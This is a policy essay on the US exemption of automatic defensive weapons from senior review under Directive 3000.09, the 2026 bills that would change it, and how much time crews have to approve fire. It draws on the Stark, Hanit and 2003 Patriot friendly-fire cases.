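In its 2012 list of exemptions, the department required that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform not start selecting its own targets if it lost contact with its operator. The 2023 list omits this rule, although any weapon that cannot finish an engagement as its operator intended must still stop or ask for further input.

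### The four conditions

For the defence of bases and crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles, the exemption has four conditions, and a weapon must meet all of them:

1. The attack is time-critical or a saturation attack: it comes too fast, or with too many weapons at once, for people to handle shot by shot.
2. An operator supervises the weapon and can end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.
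3. The target is materiel and not a person.
4. The defence is local: it protects a particular installation or platform that has people in it.

The exemption also covers only weapons that "intercept" an attempted attack. A system that searched for enemy launchers and destroyed them before they fired would need the senior review, even if it protected the same ship.

The glossary defines supervision but not "time-critical", "saturation" or "local defense", and it refers readers to the department's dictionary for "materiel". The directive also does not state how many seconds make an attack time-critical or how many missiles make a saturation attack, so the officials who apply the exemption have considerable room to interpret it. It does not require the conditions to be checked again each time a crew switches on the automatic mode. A weapon that qualified because it was designed to stop sea-skimming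 missiles remains exempt when no such threat is present, provided that commanders stay within the intended use.

### The revision ordered in June 2026

The White House memorandum dated 5 June 2026 ordered a new version of the directive within 90 days, a deadline that ran out on 3 September. It also calls for a yearly review of the directive. It does not mention the defensive exemption. It asks the Pentagon to adopt AI deliberately, respect the chain of command, and follow a broader policy of "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

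The same memorandum requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. This is similar to the directive's condition of supervision but weaker, because corrective action can come after the damage has become unacceptable.

A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a hasty rewrite. He asked what the department would do if the revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment. One of his six questions was how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons from firing on American troops (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026), the kind of error Patriot made in 2003.

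On 24 July Just Security still described the update as pending, and no replacement was public by early December. As far as anyone outside the government can tell, the 2023 version of the exemption still stands, though the department may have revised the text without publishing it.

Either of two revisions would suit the White House's wish for speed. The Pentagon could widen the exemption, for instance by dropping the word "local", or it could abolish the senior review for all autonomous weapons. Abolishing the review would also remove the four conditions from US policy, since they exist only as the terms of the exemption from it. Weapons that now have to meet the conditions could then be used more freely, even if no one had decided that the conditions were wrong.

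Counter-drone weapons would be affected early. Many are short-range defences against equipment, so there is a good case for exempting them. The Pentagon is also changing how it buys them. In November, Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* on a memo from Hegseth meant to reform the long approval processes for buying and fielding such weapons.

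### The bills of 2026

Several members of Congress introduced bills on military AI in June and July 2026. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) attributes the Senate bills to unease about the administration's changes to Pentagon AI policy. Earlier that year, the Pentagon had taken coercive measures against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to remove contract terms barring the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons. The three stand-alone bills compared here all make some allowance for automatic missile defence, but they exempt it from quite different rules.

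Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* is the strictest bill. It would forbid the Pentagon to "develop, procure, field, or employ" an autonomous weapon system, with exceptions. One exception copies the directive's clause on supervised local defence almost word for word. The bill omits the directive's clause on protecting uncrewed vehicles, so a weapon that relied on that clause would be illegal unless Congress passed a resolution naming the weapon, and that permission would expire after three years.

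Gillibrand's bill also defines terms that the Pentagon left open. It defines local defence as the defence of a "specifically defined geographic defensive area" or of a valuable physical asset, for a specific period that the department has approved. This would add a time limit that the directive lacks, although the bill does not cap its length. The bill defines a materiel target as a weapon, munition, military vehicle, vessel or aircraft, an uncrewed system, or another military object, but never an individual. Its definition of supervision matches the directive's. "Time-critical" and "saturation" remain undefined.

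Under the bill, a defensive weapon exempt from the ban would face more scrutiny than it does now. At least 30 days before fielding, the secretary of defense would have to certify to Congress that the weapon had passed legal review and realistic testing and would operate within set limits of time and place. Another section classes all operator-supervised weapons as "high-consequence" and requires an official of at least under secretary or vice chairman rank to approve them in writing before deployment. The directive exempts such defensive weapons from these officials' approval. The ban also covers the use of weapons, and the bill's section on bans and exceptions has no clause for systems already in service, so the Navy would apparently need a certificate for Phalanx.

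One of the bill's exceptions, which reads in full "Interception of surface-to-air missiles", is hard to interpret. Taken literally, it covers shooting down missiles that ground forces and ships fire at aircraft, as an aircraft might do to protect itself. The drafters may instead have meant interception *by* surface-to-air missiles, which would include Patriot and much of Aegis. On that reading, the exception would not require the defence to be local or the attack to be time-critical, so these systems would not have to rely on the clause on local defence. The bill's general conditions on testing and human judgment would still apply.

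Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act, is structured more like the directive. It would write a senior review into law and exempt the same four kinds of weapon from it. All weapons that use AI to generate, prioritise, recommend or engage targets, including exempt ones, would still have to meet the bill's other rules. A named commander would be accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, so one officer could answer for everything a ship's guns do in automatic mode. The bill would also restore the 2012 rule on lost communications and extend it to autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms.

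Schiff's main addition is that a local defence system loses its exemption from senior review if its engagement zone includes densely populated areas or essential civilian infrastructure. The reviewing officials must then certify that the system can tell military targets from civilians and civilian objects amid clutter. This addresses a weakness in the directive, which exempts a gun on the open ocean and a missile battery beside a city on the same terms. But the bill applies this safeguard only to the defence of bases and crewed platforms, so a weapon protecting an uncrewed boat in a crowded harbour would remain exempt.

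The HALO Act also defines an autonomous weapon differently from the Pentagon's directive. The directive covers weapons that can select *and* engage targets without further intervention, while Schiff's bill covers those that can identify, select *or* engage them. Many air defence systems identify tracks automatically even when a person approves every shot, so they could count as autonomous under the bill. But the bill also lists identifying potential targets among the things that a semi-autonomous weapon may do. Unless the drafters resolve this, more weapons may need the defensive exemption than they expect.

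The *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026*, a bipartisan House bill from Representatives Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs dated 16 July, takes another approach. It would require the Pentagon to identify the people responsible for each use of force that involves autonomous or AI-enabled systems, and to have human oversight, approval or a human in the loop for any decision to use them with lethal intent. For five years, someone would have to check each target against a source that did not come exclusively from AI. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* reported Beyer's reason, which is that a machine should never be able to kill someone by its own decision.

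The bill would exempt "a United States missile defense system" from these requirements, along with any other system designed to intercept, deflect or engage missiles, munitions or other weapons used against the United States or its forces. It does not require exempt systems to have a human supervisor, to target only materiel or to be used only for local defence. The exemption makes sense for the check against a second source, which a crew could not carry out in the seconds before a missile hits. It is harder to justify for the duty to identify a responsible commander, which the Pentagon could meet long before an attack.

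The bill also does not define the category it names. Patriot is surely a missile defence system, but it also shoots at crewed aircraft. Since the bill exempts the system and not the particular shot, a Patriot crew could apparently fire at an aircraft without the human oversight that the bill requires for other lethal weapons. The bill leaves Directive 3000.09 and any successor in force, so the four conditions would still apply to such a crew under Pentagon policy. But the Pentagon is under orders to rewrite the directive, and those conditions could change.

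### The defence authorisation bill

Congress passes a defence authorisation act every year, so it is the most likely way for any of these ideas to become law. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft for fiscal year 2027 on 10 June. The draft's text on autonomous weapons largely follows a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed and would, according to Liang, write the directive's review process into law. It would also require that people be able to supervise and stop the weapons, and set up a repository for reports of failures and near misses.

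The draft would prohibit lethal force by AI or autonomous technology "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). Phalanx can already meet that standard, so it would need no exemption from this prohibition. The exemption matters for the review. If Congress writes the review into law along with the directive's list of exempt weapons, the four conditions will become statute, and the Pentagon will no longer be able to change them alone.

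Weapons exempt from the senior review depend heavily on ordinary testing. The draft would make the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for checking that autonomous weapons work against an adaptive enemy, but Liang notes that the Pentagon's own budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

The House committee approved its version late on 4 June (Roll Call, *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*, 2026). It requires the Pentagon to update the directive and consider many of the same issues, but leaves more of the detail to the department. On 22 October the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include strong safeguards, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, so the final text was evidently not yet settled. No version appeared to have been enacted by early December.

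### Function, name and review

The texts define exempt defensive weapons differently and exempt them from different rules. Some exemptions cover any weapon used in a certain way, while others cover a named category of system regardless of what it does.

| Text | What the exemption lifts | How it picks out the weapons | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Senior review only | By function | All four; for defence of uncrewed vehicles, only supervision and a materiel target |
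| Gillibrand's bill | The ban on autonomous weapons; senior approval still applies | By function, plus the unclear category "interception of surface-to-air missiles" | All four, with an approved area or asset and period, plus certification to Congress |
| Schiff's HALO Act | Senior review only | By function | As in the directive, but review returns for bases and crewed platforms near dense populations or essential civilian infrastructure |
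| Beyer, Barrett and Jacobs's bill | All of the bill's rules on human responsibility and oversight | By name for US missile defence; by function for other interceptors | None for the named category; for others, the incoming weapons must be aimed at the United States or its forces |
| Senate committee's defence bill | Senior review, if Congress copies the directive's exemptions | By function, on the same assumption | The directive's, on the same assumption |

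These texts can treat the same weapon very differently. Suppose the Navy puts an automatic gun on an uncrewed patrol vessel to fire at fast attack boats, while a sailor on another ship watches and can stop it. In 2012 this gun would have needed the senior review because the vessel has no crew, but since 2023 it would not. Schiff's bill would also exempt it from review. Gillibrand's bill would forbid it unless Congress approved it by name. Under the House bill, an attack boat with people aboard is probably not a "missile, munition or other weapon", so the exemption would not apply. The sailor's oversight might still meet the bill's requirements, because the bill accepts human oversight as an alternative to approval, but for the first five years someone would also have to confirm the target from a second source.

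## Time-critical attack: when a human decision does not fit

The Pentagon's first condition for exempting local defence, that the attack be time-critical or a saturation attack, rests on an argument from necessity with three premises:

1. The attack leaves only seconds between the moment the crew detect it and the last moment at which they can usefully fire.
2. A person needs longer than that to judge each target and approve each shot.
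3. If the weapon holds fire, the ship or base is lost, along with the people in it.

Supporters conclude that the weapon must be free to fire without approval, but that follows only if automatic fire also does better than a hurried person, counting both the missiles it stops and the friendly and civilian aircraft it shoots down by mistake. The philosopher Davidovic (2022) treats this as a question of fact in *What’s Wrong with Wanting a “Human in the Loop”?*, giving ship self-defence as an example of a task in which a person's involvement may make the result worse. If it does, Davidovic argues, nobody could defend that involvement on grounds of safety.

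Davidovic also doubts that approving one target differs morally from setting criteria for many targets on equally good information. If that is right, speed matters only because people perform worse than the machine when time is short, and automatic fire against a slow attack would be just as acceptable if the computer handled it better. The US exemption is more cautious because it makes lack of time a separate condition.

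### The time budget

The curve of the Earth limits how early a ship's radar can detect a missile flying just above the waves. From a height of *h*, the horizon is √(2*Rh*) away, where *R* is the Earth's radius. The atmosphere bends radar beams slightly downwards, and engineers allow for this by treating the Earth as a third larger than it is. The missile's own height extends the distance in the same way. With heights in metres, the radar can first detect the missile at about

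4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height) kilometres.

A radar 16 metres above the water can detect a missile flying at 4 metres only within about 25 kilometres, the radar horizon (4.12 × (√16 + √4)). A missile flying at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in 82 seconds. At 900 metres a second, it takes 27 seconds.

The crew cannot use all of this time. Suppose that the ship needs 10 seconds to establish a reliable track, that its interceptor averages 900 metres a second, and that it must hit the missile at least 5 kilometres away.

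| Time left | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| From detection to impact | 82 s | 27 s |
| From detection until the missile is 5 km away | 66 s | 22 s |
| After subtracting the interceptor's flight | 60 s | 16 s |
| After subtracting 10 s for tracking | 50 s | 6 s |
| Divided among eight missiles arriving together | 6 s each | less than 1 s each |

The premise that people are too slow looks weak for a single missile at the slower speed, because a practised crew could approve a shot in the 50 seconds available. Against the faster missile, they would have six seconds. If eight slower missiles arrived together, the crew would have about ten seconds for each before any deductions, and six after them.

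The last row assumes a separate decision for each missile, but under the American definitions an operator may also select a discrete group. An officer who approved fire on eight tracks approaching together from the north-east would have 50 seconds to make one decision. This would not work if the missiles came from several directions or were mixed with friendly aircraft.

Automatic fire cannot solve every timing problem either. Suppose the ship checks whether its first interceptor has hit before launching a second, and the check takes three seconds. Against the slower missile, the crew would still have nearly 40 seconds to decide on the first shot. Against the faster one, the ship would have to launch the first interceptor before the missile came over the horizon, which even a computer that decided instantly could not do. The ship would therefore have to fire both interceptors at once or rely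 on its close-in gun for a second chance.

### Two ships whose defences were off

On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the frigate USS *Stark* in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 of its crew. *Stark* did not fire a shot or launch a decoy. The formal investigation, which the US Navy (2018) released with redactions after a freedom of information request, reconstructs the attack almost minute by minute.

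The captain knew about the Mirage by about 8.15 p.m. from a radar aircraft's reports. *Stark*'s own radar picked it up at 8.58. At 9.03 a sailor asked to send the standard radio warning, and the officer running the operations room replied, "No, wait". The Mirage turned towards the ship at 9.05, about 60 kilometres away, and nobody in the operations room noticed. Its first missile, launched at about 9.07, hit at about 9.09, some 30 seconds before the second. The crew therefore had about eleven minutes to deal with the aircraft and two to deal with the first missile.

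Phalanx was on stand-by throughout the attack. Its operator had left for the toilet at about 8.50, and nobody had taken over. The gun had sometimes failed one of its tests because of a badly connected wire, and the crew had not fired it since 22 March, although the maintenance schedule required a monthly calibration firing. The captain believed the ship was at a higher state of readiness than the officers in the operations room did. Even the decoy launchers took a sailor about 45 seconds to arm.

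A May 1988 analysis in the US Naval Institute's magazine concluded that Phalanx "might have" countered both missiles if the crew had set it to automatic and turned the ship broadside to the attack. *Stark* never turned, and the missiles may have come in along the edge of the gun's blind zone. The analysis also describes how the destroyer USS *Coontz* handled an approaching Iraqi Mirage three days before the attack on *Stark*. Its crew radioed the pilot at 39 miles and, while waiting for an answer, turned the ship broadside, put a missile on the launcher and armed the decoys. The episode shows that a crew with minutes to spare can prepare a ship without giving up the decision to fire, but it does not prove that these steps would have stopped an attack, because the pilot never turned towards *Coontz*.

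The Israeli warship INS *Hanit* had less time. On 14 July 2006, during the war in Lebanon, Hezbollah fired C-802 anti-ship missiles at it off Beirut, and one killed four sailors. Carlson's *Attack on INS Hanit* puts the launch point about 16 kilometres away and the missile's speed at 0.8 to 0.9 times the speed of sound, which gives a flight of less than a minute. The missile came from directly behind, where the ship's superstructure blocked the Phalanx gun, so the gun could not have engaged even in automatic mode. Barak, the ship's defensive missile system, would have had a "fleeting chance", but only in automatic mode, which the crew had not selected.

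Carlson's judgment about Barak is the most direct support for the argument from necessity in either case. But it is one analyst's reconstruction, made for a series of naval wargames and based largely on photographs of the damage.

The Israeli inquiry concentrated on what happened before the launch. Greenberg reports in *Ship crew didn't realize missile threat* that an officer switched off some of the ship's defences about an hour before the attack without telling the commander. The navy had considered the threat of such a missile "imaginary and unfounded". The crew also knew of a fault in one of the main radars but did not report it to the commander. Katz, in *Halutz wont oust Navy officers*, identifies the officer as a low-ranking electronics officer and the disabled system as Barak.

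The head of the Israeli navy concluded that nobody could have prevented the hit, because two other ships had detected the missile and mistaken it for Israeli jets returning from Lebanon. However, he was judging his own service, and The Jerusalem Post reported that the chief of staff was dissatisfied with the inquiry's initial findings and asked for more work. The other ships' mistake also complicates the case for automatic fire, because a rule loose enough to catch this missile might also have fired on a returning jet.

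### Close-in intercepts since 2023

On 30 January 2024 the American destroyer USS *Gravely* shot down an anti-ship cruise missile with only seconds left. CENTCOM (2024), the US military command for the Middle East, announced that Houthi forces in Yemen had fired the missile towards the Red Sea at about 11.30 p.m., but did not name the weapon the ship used. CNN's *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea* cited four officials who said that it was the Phalanx close-in gun, that the missile had come within a mile of the ship, and that American destroyers had stopped earlier missiles at eight miles or more.

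*US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact* (Tollast, 2024) gives the likely speed of such a missile as about 1,100 kilometres an hour, or 306 metres a second. At one mile, the missile was therefore about five seconds from the ship, while the earlier missiles, at eight miles, were more than 40 seconds away.

A senior defence official confirmed the use of Phalanx to Navy Times (2024) but would not explain why the destroyer's longer-range weapons had not stopped the missile. The official denied that Houthi attacks had become more sophisticated. The War Zone's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer* called the episode very unsettling because nobody had explained how the missile got through the outer defences. The officials' public accounts do not establish whether Phalanx was in automatic mode. It probably was, given how little time remained, but a sailor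 already watching the track could have fired it manually.

The Maritime Executive counted *Gravely*'s intercept as only the second time in the campaign that a Houthi weapon had come close enough for a warship to use its guns. The first was on 9 January 2024, when the British destroyer HMS *Diamond* shot down seven drones in a day.

The fighting with Iran in 2026 added many more intercepts. *US Navy destroyer downs 12 drones, 4 missiles in Middle East* (Bahtic, 2026) reports that USS *Spruance* destroyed twelve drones and four anti-ship cruise missiles on a single deployment. According to *After 40 days of combat, Navy destroyer returns home* (Hlad, 2026), USS *Frank E. Petersen Jr.* fended off scores of Iranian missiles and drones. Totals like these show that naval air defence works, but not how often a person approved the shot, which the argument from necessity depends on.

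*Stark* and *Hanit* are weak evidence that people decide too slowly. In both cases the defences were off or on stand-by because people did not expect an attack, and neither crew reached the point of struggling to approve a shot in time. These cases also cannot give a success rate for automatic or human-approved fire, because a hit on a ship leads to an inquiry, while months of automatic operation without incident, or a shot approved with 20 seconds to spare, rarely make the news. *Gravely* shows that missiles sometimes get within seconds of a well-defended ship. *Hanit* and perhaps *Stark* show that an automatic gun can be useless if the ship is pointing the wrong way.

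The cases also show that the third premise is too strong. *Stark* survived two missiles, and *Hanit* returned to port under its own power, although Carlson thinks luck saved *Hanit* because the missile struck a crane on the deck. Another missile from the same attack flew on and sank a merchant ship. A weaker premise, that holding fire risks many deaths, is enough for the argument.

A ship can also defend itself without shooting at the missile. According to the Naval Institute's analysis, *Stark*'s chaff, clouds of metallic strips that confuse a missile's radar, could have worked even if the crew had launched it very late. A ship can launch chaff automatically with little risk to anyone, because chaff will not bring down a friendly jet.

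### How much of the shortage is a choice

Much air defence allows more time than defence against sea-skimming missiles. Aircraft usually fly high enough for radar to detect them far beyond 25 kilometres, and defenders often have minutes of warning, as *Stark*'s crew did when the Mirage approached. A weapon that defends against both aircraft and missiles can face time-critical attacks as well as slow, ambiguous tracks.

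Commanders can also gain time against missiles. A radar aircraft at 3,000 metres has a line of sight to a missile 4 metres above the sea from about 234 kilometres away, a distance the missile covers in 13 minutes at 300 metres a second. In practice the radar may not be powerful enough to detect the missile at that range, or may lose it among echoes from the waves, but even a third of that distance would more than triple the warning in the first example. Layered defences also help if a ship's long-range missiles engage at eight miles or more, because people can approve those shots and leave only the incoming missiles that get through to an automatic gun.

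The ship's position also affects how much time the crew has. *Hanit* was about 16 kilometres from the coast, within the range at which a radar 16 metres up could first have detected the missile. Nine kilometres further out, a crew with such a radar would have had about 30 more seconds. Whether a crew has time to decide therefore depends partly on what the navy bought, where it sent the ship and who was on watch.

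Defenders of automatic fire can reply that an enemy who knows a crew needs 50 seconds will look for a missile that leaves only six, or will fire more missiles. Ships also cannot always stay far from shore. In 2026 *Spruance* enforced a blockade and operated near the Strait of Hormuz, which is about 39 kilometres wide at its narrowest point, where a ship is never more than about 20 kilometres from land. Radar aircraft are scarce and need protection themselves.

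I find this reply convincing for the moment of attack. Sailors facing a missile six seconds away should not have to die because an admiral put their ship in the wrong place. The reply is less convincing as a reason to exempt a weapon permanently. Commanders have plenty of time for judgment when they make most of the choices that create the time shortage, hours or years before the attack. The directive's exemption applies whether or not they could have avoided that shortage.

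Automatic mode also has to be on before the attack to help. A crew who wait until they see the missile may not have time to switch it on, so they will sometimes leave the gun in automatic mode while the only aircraft nearby are friendly or civilian. The justification then rests on a prediction that an attack will leave too little time for a human decision. If no such attack comes, the crew have risked a mistaken shot for no benefit.

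### A minimum of five seconds

In April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed that Congress require a human decision window of at least five seconds before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the window when a mission required it, provided that they notified Congress. Time-critical defensive systems would be exempt if they could not tolerate any delay.

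ARI argues that people need about three seconds to build a minimal understanding of a situation, and that their understanding improves until about seven. It describes five seconds as the low end of what is workable, and accepts that operators also need good training and displays. Yet in the same document it argues that when an engagement lasts ten seconds or less, the difference between automatic and manual modes is meaningless because nobody can assess and override a recommendation in time. If so, five seconds is too short to protect human judgment.

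ARI wants a person's approval to become the normal requirement, but its proposal leaves the meaning of "decision window" unclear. The term could mean that the weapon waits five seconds and then fires unless someone objects, in which case an operator who was distracted or away from the console would count as having consented.

One of ARI's sources for these figures is a driving experiment, *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017), in which 34 people watched animated clips of motorway traffic lasting between 1 and 20 seconds. After each clip, they placed the surrounding cars on a plan of the road and indicated whether each was faster or slower than their own. They placed the cars more accurately as the clips lengthened, up to about 7 to 12 seconds, and their judgments of speed were still improving at 20 seconds.

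The comparison with air defence is only approximate. A radar operator reads a target's speed from the screen and may have been following the situation for hours, while the participants started each clip knowing nothing. But the operator must also judge whether an object is hostile, which the participants did not have to do. If anything, the results suggest that five seconds is too short to understand a new situation from the beginning.

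Five seconds may be enough to recognise something familiar. Lu and colleagues cite an older experiment in which radiologists who saw X-ray images for a quarter of a second detected 70% of obvious cancers but only 30% of subtle ones. With unlimited time, they detected 98% and 74%. Similarly, an operator might recognise a typical sea-skimming missile at a glance, or remember that a friendly helicopter is due from that direction. A friendly jet that looks like a missile on radar is more like a subtle cancer, and a human check matters most in that case.

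An operator cannot gather new information in five seconds. The Navy's 1987 rules set out the exact words of the first radio warning to an unidentified aircraft, including the aircraft's course, speed and altitude and the warship's bearing and range. Reading that message aloud takes perhaps 15 seconds, not counting the pilot's reply. A five-second window therefore mostly lets operators act on what they already know. That is useful, but the window could become what Davidovic calls "pretend human control" if officials treated it as proof that someone had judged the target.

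ARI's exemption for time-critical defence might cover systems like Patriot, whose shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003 are ARI's main historical evidence for a minimum decision window. If Congress exempted whole systems, a Patriot crew with a minute to spare would have no right to that window, just like a Phalanx crew with five seconds.

Congress could instead tie the exemption to the time left in each engagement. The computer already estimates when a target will arrive, so it could request approval whenever there is time to wait for an answer and still fire, and engage automatically only when there is not. A 20-second approval window would fit the single slower missile in the table, but the faster one would trigger automatic fire. However, a computer that mistook a friendly jet for an incoming missile could also calculate that there was no time for approval, and fire without it.

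## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the first two weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot's software labelled two friendly jets as incoming missiles, and American crews shot them down, killing three airmen. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to the aircraft. Britain published a summary of its inquiry into the first shootdown, but the US Army kept its own inquiry secret, and outsiders know it mainly through quotations.

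### The mission and the false tracks

A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US secretary of defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. It counted up to 40 American Patriot units and 22 from four other countries. The units were assigned to stop ballistic missiles and not to shoot at aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. A friendly aircraft was therefore in most danger when the computer misclassified it as a ballistic or anti-radiation missile.

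Crews had seen such mistakes before the invasion. Riggs (2004), who covered a Patriot battalion in Kuwait for a Dallas television station, describes in *Blue On Blue* how its screens showed missiles that did not exist. Once, an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst into the operations room shouting at the soldiers not to shoot, and they told Riggs that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. The battalion commander demanded an explanation from Raytheon's representative, whose colleagues could not reproduce the false tracks for training. An Army briefing, posted online by mistake, recorded that a battery in Jordan had met the same problem and that nobody had warned some units in Kuwait.

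### The Tornado

The first shootdown happened at 2.48 a.m. Kuwait time on 23 March. The Royal Air Force uses that date, but most official documents use 22 March, the date in Greenwich Mean Time. Two RAF Tornados were returning to Ali Al Salem air base from a mission over Iraq. The second, ZG710, had just begun its descent and was at about 5,500 metres when a Patriot interceptor hit it, instantly killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

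The fullest account is the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the RAF board of inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile was flying straight at them. They sent an IFF challenge and got no reply. The track met every criterion for an anti-radiation missile, and their rules of engagement allowed them to fire at one in self-defence, so they launched. The summary does not name the engagement mode, but it describes the launch as the crew's decision.

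The crew had about a minute to decide. FlightGlobal reports slightly less, and says the operators were newly trained, were monitoring up to 50 tracks and had engaged a real ballistic missile the day before. The jet was 25 kilometres away, a distance an object would cover in about 30 seconds at 800 metres a second and in two minutes at 200 metres a second. These speeds are only illustrative, but they show how the wrong classification also shortened the time the crew believed they had. The British board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

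Several safeguards had failed before the crew reached that point:

- **Classification.** The computer's criteria covered the many types of anti-radiation missile available worldwide, and so were very broad. A Tornado descending towards its base fitted them. The board thought the Army should have set much tighter criteria, based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.
- **The aircraft's IFF.** Ground crew had checked the encrypted mode, Mode 4, before the engines started. The board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any challenge during the whole mission. It considered a power failure the likeliest cause, of a kind that might not trigger a cockpit warning.
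- **The battery's IFF.** Its equipment for Mode 4 worked, but it had no codes loaded for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. If the power failure had silenced the Tornado's whole transponder, the codes would not have helped. The board still concluded that their absence had made the accident more likely.
- **Communications.** The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew reached their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and had no wider picture of who was flying where.
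- **Routing.** The Tornado followed the published procedures for speed and height, but the people who wrote them had not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries.

Early press accounts had blamed the airmen for leaving their IFF off. The board rejected this and found that the navigator had not disabled it, by accident or on purpose.

### The F-16

Neither the Army nor the Air Force appears to have published an inquiry into the second event. According to Central Command's short account, in Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*, a Patriot radar locked on to an F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf on 24 March. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* reports that the battery had locked on in preparation for firing.

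Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* reports, without naming its source, that the crew had left the system to run automatically so that they could take cover, and that it misidentified the F-16 as an enemy. If this is right, nobody was at the console to stop a launch. The label on the screen and the time the system needed before it could fire are not public.

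The Defense Science Board described the event as an American aircraft firing on what its pilot believed was an enemy missile battery. Pilots also had reason to fear their own side's Patriots. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes an account of allied aircrews who had to drop chaff, manoeuvre hard and call radar aircraft for help before a Patriot would break its lock. The only real anti-radiation missile in these three events came from an American jet and hit the battery.

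### The F/A-18

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two Navy F/A-18s near Karbala, in central Iraq, on their way back to the aircraft carrier USS *Kitty Hawk*. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes what happened, based on a summary that Central Command released 20 months later. One Patriot battery mistook White's jet for an Iraqi missile and notified the battalion's command centre, which also designated it a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery and the unit it was defending. Each report made the others more believable. The command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, and White was killed.

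According to Riggs, who relies mostly on unnamed Army sources, the second battery's crew saw the symbol for a ballistic missile, with a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on their own position. It looked like none of the false tracks they had learned to distrust. An officer in the command centre ordered the battery to bring its launchers from standby to ready, which triggered an automatic launch. The crew could have called up the track's speed, which would have shown whether it was a jet or a ballistic missile, but the interceptors launched before anyone did.

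Accounts of the last human decision differ. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a 2019 study by the Center for Naval Analyses, a research organisation that works for the US Navy. In that study's account, the system recommended firing and the operator approved "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". In Riggs's account, the order that mattered was about the launchers, and nobody separately approved a shot at this target. The difference is hard to settle because Riggs's sources said that none of the battalion's data recorders was working. In both accounts, a person took the last step before launch without checking the target's speed.

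A third battery, about 100 miles to the south, had more time when the other F/A-18 suddenly changed on its screen from an unknown object into a ballistic missile. Its officers had orders to launch, but they examined the flight data and held fire. The next day the battery that had shot White down saw 15 ballistic missiles on its screen at once and lost contact with the command centre. It had authority to fire in that situation, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did nothing. Riggs's sources believed that the tracks were friendly aircraft.

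It is unclear why the software showed a missile where there was a jet. John Pike, a defence analyst, told Riggs that several radars were each reporting a separate track and that this had confused the computer. That explanation would fit Hawley's belief that an interceptor's own seeker found a friendly aircraft where no missile existed.

### Where the inquiries differ

Central Command attributed the Tornado's loss to the failure of its IFF. According to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), Central Command's investigators found no negligence and concluded that the Patriot crew had followed its procedures and rules of engagement. The British board listed the IFF fault as only one of eight contributory factors. The other seven were the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training, the battery's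 isolation, its IFF procedures, the routing of aircraft, and the instructions to aircrew about flying without IFF. The British list is more convincing, because a broken transponder explains why the Tornado could not show that it was friendly but not why the computer classified it as a missile.

Following the rules of engagement was part of the problem, as the British board concluded that they were not robust enough to stop a crew from shooting down a mislabelled friendly aircraft. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), an MIT thesis on the Tornado shootdown, starts from the point that accidents in complex systems can happen even if no single part has failed. In this case one part did fail, but the broad criteria, the permissive rules and the trusting crew all worked as the Army had intended.

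The Defense Science Board, which examined the whole war, stressed three weaknesses. Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Patriot, Aegis and radar aircraft did not share a common picture of the sky, so a battery could be "very much alone". The system also ran largely automatically, with operators trained to trust its software. The board thought such a design would be needed against heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to the conditions in Iraq.

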